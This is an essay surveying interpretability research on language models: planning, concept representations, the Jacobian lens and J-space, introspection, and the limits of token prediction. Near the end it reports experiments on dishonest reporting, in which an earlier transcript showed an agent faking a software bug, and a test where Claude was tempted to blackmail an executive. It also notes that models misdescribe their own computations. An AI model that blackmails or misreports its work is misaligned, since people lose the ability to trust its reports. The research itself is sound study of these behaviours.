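The same small model does seem to plan when it writes some code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma 2 2B had solved, and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second value, which has index 1 because Python indexes start at zero. A feature promoting "1" influenced the comma that introduces the sorting rule, eight tokens before the model wrote "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and left out the sorting rule.

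Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace its plan to write "2" to a feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. At that position the model had not yet processed the description of what to find, so the feature can't have held a plan for this formula, even though it met their criteria. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted the program for some other reason.

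The strongest evidence is for planning one token beyond the next in Qwen3 14B, and across a line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "rabbit" was active before the line began. The evidence from code is for planning at a similar distance, but it is weaker. None of these experiments shows a model planning the specific words of a paragraph. They also didn't test the strongest current models, which may plan further ahead, since most of the measures improve with model size.

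Hanna and Ameisen cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's suggestion that pretraining may give models less reason to plan. When a model wrongly predicts "a" during pretraining, its next prediction still follows the "an" in the real text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has written itself, so it does have to continue from its mistakes.

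Post-training seems to improve planning for some tasks, though the evidence is mixed and the pretrained models could already do some planning. The pretrained-only version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 improvised programming tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the formula task, it had a feature for a minus sign that led it to a wrong formula, and suppressing this feature restored the right one. Maar and colleagues also found stronger effects after instruction tuning. The pretrained-only Qwen3 models were much worse than the tuned versions at choosing "is", but slightly better at choosing "an".

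### A planned word or a planned concept

In the experiments on "a" and "an", the plan has to include the specific word, because a representation of the concept alone could not determine the article. "Accountant" and "bookkeeper" can describe the same person, but "accountant" takes "an" and "bookkeeper" takes "a". Rhyme also depends on the specific word, since "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and "bunny" doesn't.

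The plan may include more than the word's sound or spelling. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" into poems, and in one of them the model ended its line with "a timid hare". A feature that represented only the sound or spelling of "rabbit" would not lead to "hare". Word associations might, since the two words appear in similar contexts, so this doesn't establish that the model planned a concept. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the features for planned words also don't seem to be specific to planning, but appear to represent the word wherever it occurs.

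Their Spanish task could have separated the two more clearly. In it, the model has to name the sea animal with eight tentacles, and must write "el" before "pulpo" because the noun is masculine. The researchers found that some of the features active before the article respond to the English word "octopus". English nouns have no grammatical gender, so these features can't lead to "el" until the model has connected them with the Spanish noun. This would fit a plan that starts from a concept shared between languages, or from English as a default.

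However, changing these features had little effect on the article. The models had few of them, and even the best model chose "la" correctly less than 60 percent of the time. The English features show that the model had information about the octopus before it wrote the article, but not that it used this information to choose the article.

A better test might give the model the wrong indefinite article. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped "a" and "an", the best models still wrote the intended word 30 to 40 percent of the time, as in "a accountant". If many of the other answers were synonyms that fit the article, such as "a bookkeeper", the models would have kept the concept and changed only the word.

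## From an internal concept to the words that express it

A language model assigns "accountant" and "bookkeeper" separate probabilities, even where either word would do. Readers usually care much more about what a sentence means than about which synonym it uses. The probability of a meaning is divided among all the wordings that express it, so the most probable word may not express the most probable meaning.

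### Adding up the synonyms

Suppose a story has reached the moment when the lights come on in Mara's flat, and the text so far ends "Mara looked". A model gives the next token these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Completed word | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "calm" | 0.35 | calm | 0.35 |
| "surprised" | 0.30 | surprised | 0.30 |
| "aston" | 0.20 | astonished ("ished" follows with 0.95) | 0.19 |
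| "shocked" | 0.14 | shocked | 0.14 |

"Calm" is the most likely single word, but the three words for surprise have a combined probability of 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.14 = 0.63. A program that always takes the most probable token will therefore write that Mara looked calm, even though sampling would produce one of the words for surprise 63 percent of the time.

For a meaning m and a text x, the sum is

P(m | x) = Σ P(w | x), with w running over all wordings that express m in this context

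Deciding which wordings to include is difficult. "Shocked" may mean "appalled" rather than "surprised", and "Mara looked as if she might drop her keys" conveys surprise without using any of the three words. Nobody can list every such continuation, so in practice the sum is an estimate.

Holtzman, West and colleagues named the problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). At the time, researchers often tested models such as GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model gave the highest probability. If the right option was "computer", some of its probability might go to "PC", which wasn't among the options, and a wrong option could win. Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short prompt that indicated only the type of task. This improved accuracy for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on a variety of tests. It stops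 an option from losing merely because its wording is rare, though it doesn't add together the probabilities of synonyms.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues later showed that competition between synonyms was only part of the problem. Listing the options in the prompt raised the probability that models gave them, but didn't always make the models' choices more accurate.

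### Measuring uncertainty about the meaning

Synonyms also make a model look less certain than it is. In the example about Mara, the entropy over words is about 1.40, counting the remaining 0.02 of probability as one outcome. Counting the three words for surprise as one removes the uncertainty about which of them the model will use, and the entropy falls to 0.74.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this distinction to find answers that a model has made up. They sample several answers to the same question. A second model then judges, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question, and the method puts answers that do into one group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, while "Rome" gets its own group. The researchers add up the probabilities within each group c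 and compute

semantic entropy = − Σ P(c) log P(c)

High semantic entropy means that the model's answers differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because answers with the same meaning fall into one group and the entropy is low.

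The second model does the grouping, so this result doesn't show that the first model represents meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because linear probes could estimate the semantic entropy from the model's internal states while it produced a single answer. Those states therefore carry information about whether other answers would agree in meaning, though a probe can't show that the model uses that information.

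### What a model is poised to say

A model can also have a concept available without writing any word for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts in Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the model's state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token now or later.

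To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the state at one layer would change the final layer's state, both at the same position and at later ones. For tiny changes the relation is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. They average this matrix over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ at or after t

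To read a state h, they apply

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

where U is the unembedding and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Without J, this is the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the state tends to make the model write. In any one text, a state may promote a word for reasons peculiar to that text, and averaging over unrelated texts removes most of these effects.

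*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why later tokens matter. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before any question about his sport appears in the text. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens based only on the next token can easily miss it.

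In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The sentence mentioned no fruit, but partway through, "orange" topped the lens's list in several layers. Gurnee and colleagues found such readable content only in the middle layers. The lists were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token of the copied text.

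Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that a few of these directions can combine to form. The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

### Replacing France with China

The lens selects directions by their effect on output, so they should affect what the model writes. The model can also use them for concepts it never writes down. For example, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

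They make the exchange by measuring how much of each direction the state contains and swapping the two amounts. If V holds the two directions and c the two amounts, the new state is

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Everything in the state outside those two directions stays the same.

The "France" experiment tested whether the model uses one representation to answer different questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. A direction that only promoted the word "China" would not be expected to produce a different, correct answer for each question.

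The swap usually works less well than in this example. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, it made the answer that fit the swapped-in concept the model's first choice in 76, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures involved concepts that were barely present in the lens beforehand. The model may represent those concepts in some other form, or may not need them to answer the question.

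In two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer directly, as it should if the model first works out the concept and then uses it. If swapping the countries worked because "France" and "Paris" have similar directions, so that the swap also introduced part of the answer, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth.

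Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the model's representation. Without using the lens, they found a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging the model's states from other prompts that implied it. The part of this direction inside the J-space explained only 10 to 15 percent of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest of the direction changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

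### Fluent text with the concept removed or replaced

To find out what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was likely to write next, so that any damage wouldn't come from deleting the output.

With the strongest version of this treatment, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It could still classify the mood of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and copy the part of a passage that answered a question. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written text could hold the intermediate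 results.

In the full results, performance on trivia questions without the J-space fell below the smaller model's level, even though Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, counts recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The drop may have occurred because the model has to produce the wording of a trivia answer itself, whereas a multiple-choice question supplies it. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

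A more targeted experiment used Spanish passages that never named the language. After the researchers replaced the model's internal concept of "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

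The model must still have represented the language as Spanish somewhere, or it couldn't have continued the text correctly. But the state that controlled its answers about the language was different from the one that controlled its grammar. The same was true of the character count that models use to place line breaks. The lens showed no numbers while the model was only breaking lines, but showed them when the model had to say how long a line was. Swapping these numbers changed the stated length but not the line breaks.

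### Concepts with no one-token name

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can show a concept's name only if the tokenizer has a single token for it. When Claude read a story that tempted it to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black" and "ext", and a person had to guess that these began "blackmail" and perhaps "extortion". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the closest token it showed was "phot". If a tokenizer split "astonished" as in the example about Mara, the lens could show at most "aston".

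This is a limit of the lens, so we can infer little about the model from it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with a second method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally continue but that did not contain it. They then averaged the model's states at the ends of those passages and adjusted the result to pick out what distinguished that word from the others.

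The template lens read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It also allowed swaps that did not work with the token directions. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the two names did not. As the length of the unspoken concepts increased from one token to four, the original lens got much worse at finding them, while the template lens's performance hardly changed.

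The template lens sometimes skips an intermediate concept and shows the answer too early, and someone has to choose its list of words in advance. A third method, the oracle lens, avoids a fixed list by training another model to propose phrases. For a message about an overdose of acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, one of its phrases was "this dosage be toxic". However, the method takes a lot of compute, and its phrases accounted for only 31 percent of the variance in the adjusted activations.

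Even for concepts that do have a token, the lists need careful reading. After Claude had read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After Claude had read the names of eight animals, the lens showed many others that the text hadn't mentioned. Claude was presumably representing something like "sea creatures" or "animals" rather than thinking of each one separately, and the lens could show that only as a cluster of words. Nanda likewise doubts that concepts and tokens correspond one to one, since many models split "22" into two digits but probably have a single representation of the number.

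Gurnee and colleagues add that the lens shows which concepts are active but not how they relate to each other. A list with "surprised", "Mara" and "guests" would be the same whether Mara or her guests were surprised.

### What outsiders made of it

The comparison in the title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper is with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. Two of the theory's developers assess the comparison in Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They consider the work a landmark and think the J-space does make information widely available within the model, but they list several differences from the brain:

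- In the brain, information should enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. They found this incompletely demonstrated, although experiments added after their first draft showed the model settling sharply on one reading of an ambiguous input.
- Twenty-five active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Many of the 25 may be facets of one idea, however, and later tests suggested only one or two unrelated ideas per layer.
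- The J-space has no dedicated units, and a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that keep a thought active in the brain.
- Claude has no body, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

These reservations matter a great deal for any claim about consciousness, but less for whether the model has concepts that it can put into words. A system could use one representation of France to answer several questions without resembling a brain in any of these ways. Dehaene and Naccache's remark about self-knowledge is more relevant here. They point to earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them.

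Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. His results were somewhat less clear-cut, because on some prompts changing the answer worked about as well as changing the intermediate concept. On those prompts, the suspicion about "France" and "Paris" could still be right. He is convinced that models keep intermediate concepts in a form that many later computations can use, and he thinks the lens roughly approximates that form.

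*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, reports a smaller check. It applied the lens to a spider question in Google's Gemma 3 4B, and "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. The check used a single prompt and did not alter the model's internal states, so it supports the lens as a way to read those states but does not test their causal role.

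### When "I am surprised" is a report

A language model trained on many letters, reviews and novels in which somebody writes "I am surprised" can produce that sentence wherever such a text would contain it. The sentence reports an internal state only if that state is part of the reason the model writes it. If it is, changing the state while keeping the prompt the same should change the sentence.

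In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report a concept added to its activations. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the direction for a concept in half the trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

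In one successful trial, the injected direction came from text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought about loudness or shouting. The model had not yet written any word related to the concept when it reported noticing something, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text.

Models with only pretraining did much worse. They often produced reports of detecting a thought when there was none, as one would expect of a system that continues the conversation plausibly.

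Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test with the Jacobian lens. They began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely completion was "elephant". When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, the completion changed to "lightning". At a suitable injection strength, the model named the injected concept in 54 percent of trials. That figure fell to 9 percent when the researchers disabled the one percent of attention heads that best carry J-space content between positions. Disabling random heads did not cause a similar drop.

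The 54 percent isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent, because a model whose answer already claims a detection only has to name the concept, and there is no false-positive rate for this version. Also, a direction for "lightning" makes the model say "lightning" by construction. However, the model wrote the word only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought.

The answer "elephant" shows how easily a model can fill such a gap, but it may not have been a pure guess. The lens already showed "elephant" while the model was processing the question, so the model could have been reporting a concept that was active in its own states, though no researcher had put it there.

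Later work on open models makes the reports look less precise. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection of injected concepts but found that models could often detect something unusual without identifying the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The words "I notice something" in such an answer may depend on an internal state while the rest of the sentence follows a familiar pattern.

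A model could also use its concept of surprise to write "I am surprised" without being surprised. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions from a band of layers, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical. So did its descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The same representations seem to support both kinds of description, so vivid first-person language is not evidence that the model is in the state it describes.

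To test directly whether Claude's "I am surprised" expresses an internal concept of surprise, researchers could ask it to summarise a missing attachment, then suppress the "surprised" emotion vector and see whether it stops saying it is surprised. They would also need a prompt in which the phrase is customary but nothing unexpected has happened, such as a thank-you letter for a party the writer had helped to plan. If Claude wrote "I was so surprised" in that letter regardless of its internal state, it would be following the conventions of thank-you letters.

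### What ties the concept to the wording

A concept causally affects the model's wording, and can do so through several stages. Many later computations can use a state such as "China". The question, the language of the text and the grammar of the sentence determine which words that state promotes, and the final layers convert the result into token probabilities. Because these factors vary between prompts, the same swap could lead to "Beijing" after one prompt and "Asia" after another.

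Training on wording can also change which concepts become active. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it, without interruptions, on tasks where an earlier part of the transcript showed an agent faking a software bug. The model's score for dishonest reporting fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although it wrote no reflections. Directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active while it read the task. Removing 176 such directions raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, removing similar directions reversed only part of the improvement, so other changes must have contributed.

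A fluent sentence reveals little about this chain of causes. Claude continued a passage in good Spanish while the state it used to answer questions about the language had been changed to French, so a reader couldn't have predicted its answers from its fluency. In the example about Mara, the single word "calm" would be just as misleading, because the model put most of its probability on words for surprise. Sampling many continuations and grouping them by meaning would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the words for surprise came from a shared concept or from separate associations. Finding that out requires intervening on the internal state that produces them.

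## What training on tokens teaches and what it leaves out

If a pretrained model has a state for surprise, that state formed because it improved the model's token predictions, or as a side effect of something else that did. The case for expecting such a state therefore depends on how much a model's predictions improve when it tracks what a text is about.

### What it costs to ignore meaning

Suppose one story begins "Nobody had told Mara about the party" and another begins "Somebody had told Mara about the party". Both then continue in the same words up to "When the lights came on, Mara looked". Let the chance that Mara is surprised be 0.9 in the first story and 0.1 in the second, and let the next token depend on her state as follows (all the numbers are invented):

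| Next token | If Mara is surprised | If she isn't |
|---|---|---|
| "surprised" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "calm" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| anything else | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The probability of a token y after a text x adds up the possibilities for Mara's state c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), with c running over both states

In the first story, "surprised" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and "calm" has a probability of 0.15. In the second story, "surprised" has a probability of 0.15 and "calm" has 0.55.

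A model with the same internal state for both stories would make the same prediction for both. If the stories are equally common, its best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.35. Its average surprisal at this token is then 1.10 instead of 0.97, counting all other tokens as one outcome. Training lowers the loss, so it favours weights that give the two stories different internal states.

This pressure can be very weak. If a choice like this came up once in a million tokens, getting it right would lower the average loss by only about 0.0000001 per token. A model could also get it right with a narrow rule about the words "nobody had told". Using one state for "astonished" and "taken aback" doesn't directly lower the loss, because a model with unlimited memory could keep a separate state for every wording and predict its training text just as well. Sharing a state helps because the number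 of weights is limited and because what the model learns from one wording then carries over to others.

### A theorem about hidden concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turn this line of thought into a theorem. They assume that hidden concepts generate all text. If c is a combination of values for all the concepts, x the text so far and y the next token, then

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) · p(y | c) · p(c), with c running over all combinations

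They ask what a model trained only on x and y would learn about c. Under certain conditions, the model's final internal state f(x), from which it computes its predictions, is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

The brackets hold a list with one entry for each combination of concepts, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. So the state is a linear transformation of the log probabilities an ideal reader would give each combination. If two texts differ only in whether a character is surprised, their states differ along a direction for surprise. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains why linear probes can read concepts from a model and why steering can change them.

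Some of the conditions are easy to accept. One is that the output vectors of enough tokens differ in linearly independent ways, which is almost certain when the starting weights are random. Another is that the model predicts perfectly, given enough data and a flexible enough network. No real model predicts perfectly, but theorems of this kind usually assume it.

The theorem also assumes that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues admit that a writer's tone or intention may not show in the text, which is why their result is only approximate.

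The hardest condition to accept is that a single token barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend it by saying that only a few concepts generate any given token, while each concept can lead to many different tokens. But in the first story about Mara, the probability that she isn't surprised is 2 percent if the next token is "surprised" and 40 percent if it is "calm". The approximation requires the ratio of these probabilities to be close to 1, and here it is about 20. The condition fails most for the tokens whose prediction improves most when a model tracks surprise.

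The starting assumption also requires a broader meaning of "concept" than usual. In the formula, the next token depends on the earlier text only through the concepts, c. But after "unh", the next token is "appiness" because of the spelling. To fit such cases, the concepts would have to include facts like "the text is partway through the word 'unhappiness'". If "concept" is defined that broadly, even a sceptic who thinks that models represent only patterns in text could accept the theorem.

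In simulations with small artificial data sets, Liu and colleagues could read the hidden variables more accurately when the data determined them more fully, as the theorem predicts. For real models, they could test only a consequence of the theorem. They took 27 pairs that differ in one two-valued concept, computed a direction for each concept, and trained a linear classifier for each. In the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models they tried, each classifier lined up with its own concept's direction much more than with the others. This result supports the theorem only weakly, because static word embeddings also have consistent directions for differences such as "king" and "queen". The theorem gives a reason why token prediction could produce states for concepts, but it doesn't show that token prediction did so in any particular model.

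### Concepts elicited from definitions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a reverse dictionary task. Llama 3 70B received example descriptions paired with the right words, then had to supply the word for a new description. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". The model gave the exact word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24.

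To check whether the model was only copying, the researchers paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. The model repeated the wrong label when this was the only example, but it gave the right word more often as they added correct examples for other concepts. Scrambling the word order of the descriptions made its answers worse, so the model was using the order of the words as well as the words themselves.

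Xu and colleagues then compared the states that the descriptions produced with human judgements. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the states correlated with the ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for the static embedding FastText. In a second test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's states predicted their choice 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 43.5 percent for FastText and 33 percent for guessing.

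The model's advantage over word statistics is large in the first test and smaller in the second. Vectors that distinguish the dictionary senses of a word scored 49.7 percent on the pictures, almost as high as the model's score. The model also had more information, since its input was whole descriptions. A fairer baseline would average the static vectors of the words in each description, as Barenholtz did for stories about emotions. Still, the model was trained only on text, and its states partly predicted how people group things they see.

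### Likely and unlikely answers

If training on tokens shapes what a model learns, it should also leave recognisable weaknesses. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted some of these from the training objective alone. They reasoned that a system trained to find probable text would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

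One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The steps are the same for any message, so an unlikely sentence should be no harder to decode than a likely one. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97 percent of the time for likely answers and 53 percent for unlikely ones.

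The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over a hundred times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

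These GPT-4 results are now dated, but in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. It did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. For instance, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or second letters of words. A difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

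The effect of answer probability persisted more clearly. Accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely, and the model tended to write more hidden reasoning tokens before giving an unlikely answer. Training for reasoning had therefore reduced the influence of probability without removing it. This result is for a model from September 2024, so the effect may be a different size in the reasoning models of 2026. As McCoy and colleagues suggest, a model that can run code can avoid the problem by using a decoding program, which works equally well on likely and unlikely sentences.

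GPT-4's predictions about what a sentence would say affected what it decoded from the cipher, which counts against describing it as simply carrying out the procedure. But the results don't show that it had no concept of a shift. A person reading bad handwriting also guesses at what the writer probably meant, and makes more errors when the message is strange.

Letter counting is a similar case. In an example from McCoy and colleagues' 2023 paper, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string, then answered 30 for a string of 29. Tokens are part of the difficulty, because a model has to learn which letters each one contains. The paper also points to another cause: "30" occurs much more often in text than "29", so the round number is a good guess when the count is uncertain.

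A model trained on tokens can still learn to count characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, counts the characters in a line to place line breaks. Pretraining often rewarded that count, whereas few texts state how many letters a string has. GPT-4's error is one example from a 2023 model, so it illustrates how the objective can cause a mistake but doesn't show how well current models count.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

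Definitions are common in text, and a model might learn to write them without learning to use the concepts they define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this gap. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, says that the word doesn't rhyme.

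Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly and still misinterprets the concept, it has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

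"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing new ones and 0.40 for editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

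The 0.55 corresponds to an actual error rate of about 27 percent on the classifications. Guessing would be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The scale is legitimate, but it is easy to misread 0.55 as 55 percent wrong because the other two rates are ordinary shares of wrong answers.

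A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. They give examples of errors they think no one who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong post argues that people also have a gap between what they can define and what they can apply, even if it is smaller. Many students could define a Shakespearean sonnet and then write one with a faulty metre.

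Human errors may not be so orderly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and 46 open models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing one word so that a different answer became correct led people and models to make similar mistakes. This suggests that people, too, can handle one version of a problem and fail on a close variant, though the study didn't test definitions.

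Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. The two answers conflicted about 32 percent of the time for GPT-4o, about 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2 percent or less for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

This test is informative without a human baseline, because a model that rejects its own examples does not apply the same standard for the concept when writing and when judging. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret, because it was consistent with itself but misapplied concepts about as often as the other models. It may have learned slightly wrong concepts, or its answers may have differed from the graders' on matters of judgement, such as which psychological biases appear in Reddit posts.

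A model can also give a right answer without using the right concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) studied puzzles in which the solver must work out the abstract rule that changes one grid into another. OpenAI's o3 rivalled people in accuracy when it received the grids as text. But for about 27 percent of its correct answers, the rule it stated was wrong or wasn't the one the puzzle was designed to test. People stated the intended rules considerably more often. In other cases, a model stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid.

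A model may state a rule other than the one it used, since models can describe their own computations incorrectly. Even so, a model that can define a concept, answer questions about it correctly or apply it successfully evidently fails at another of these tasks more often than the exam method assumes. A single success or failure is poor evidence of whether a model has the concept.

### Training with the answer in view

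The argument from loss shows that a model would predict better if it tracked certain things, but not that training will find a way to track them. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a constructed task on which training fails.

During pretraining, a language model always continues from the correct tokens, a method researchers call teacher forcing, whereas during generation it continues from its own.

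A familiar criticism concerns generation. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at every token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this criticism assumes training has already produced a good predictor. Such a model might still recover, for example if another program checked its work and made it go back. Their own example is a model that never becomes a good predictor.

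In this task, several paths lead away from a central starting point, and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the connections in random order, and has to write out the path from start to goal. It is easiest to work backwards from the goal, since only one path leads from there to the start.

Under teacher forcing, the model needs to look ahead only to predict the first step. Once it has the correct first step, it can find the second by looking up which connection begins there, and it can find the rest in the same way. The model could otherwise have learned about the whole path from the later steps, but the lookup already predicts them. It must therefore learn a long chain of reasoning from a single token. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

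With five paths, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the others has a total loss of ln 5 (about 1.61), all of it from the first step. Finding the correct path would remove this loss, but neither a transformer nor Mamba, which has a different architecture, learned to do so. Models could learn the task in some settings when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to predict several tokens at once without seeing the correct earlier ones.

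This shows that a useful internal computation can fail to develop even when it would reduce the loss, but not that such failures are typical of language. Qwen3 14B chooses "an" in anticipation of "accountant", and Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts the line, so training on text teaches models to look ahead to some extent. Ordinary text may provide easier intermediate steps to learn than a random list of connections. Reinforcement learning also removes this particular shortcut because it doesn't supply the correct first step.

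### Training on concepts directly

If predicting tokens is an indirect way to learn concepts, developers could try to add concepts to the training objective. In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training treats "mom" as an error when the text has "mother". They trained Llama 3 8B further on about 8,000 sentences. In these sentences, they grouped each noun with alternatives from a dictionary or a language model. "Mom", "mommy" and "mother" would form one group.

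They tried two methods. One added copies of each sentence with the alternative nouns and trained on them as usual. The other changed the objective, so that the model had to raise the average log probability of all n words in a group:

(1/n) Σ log p(w | sentence), with w running over the group

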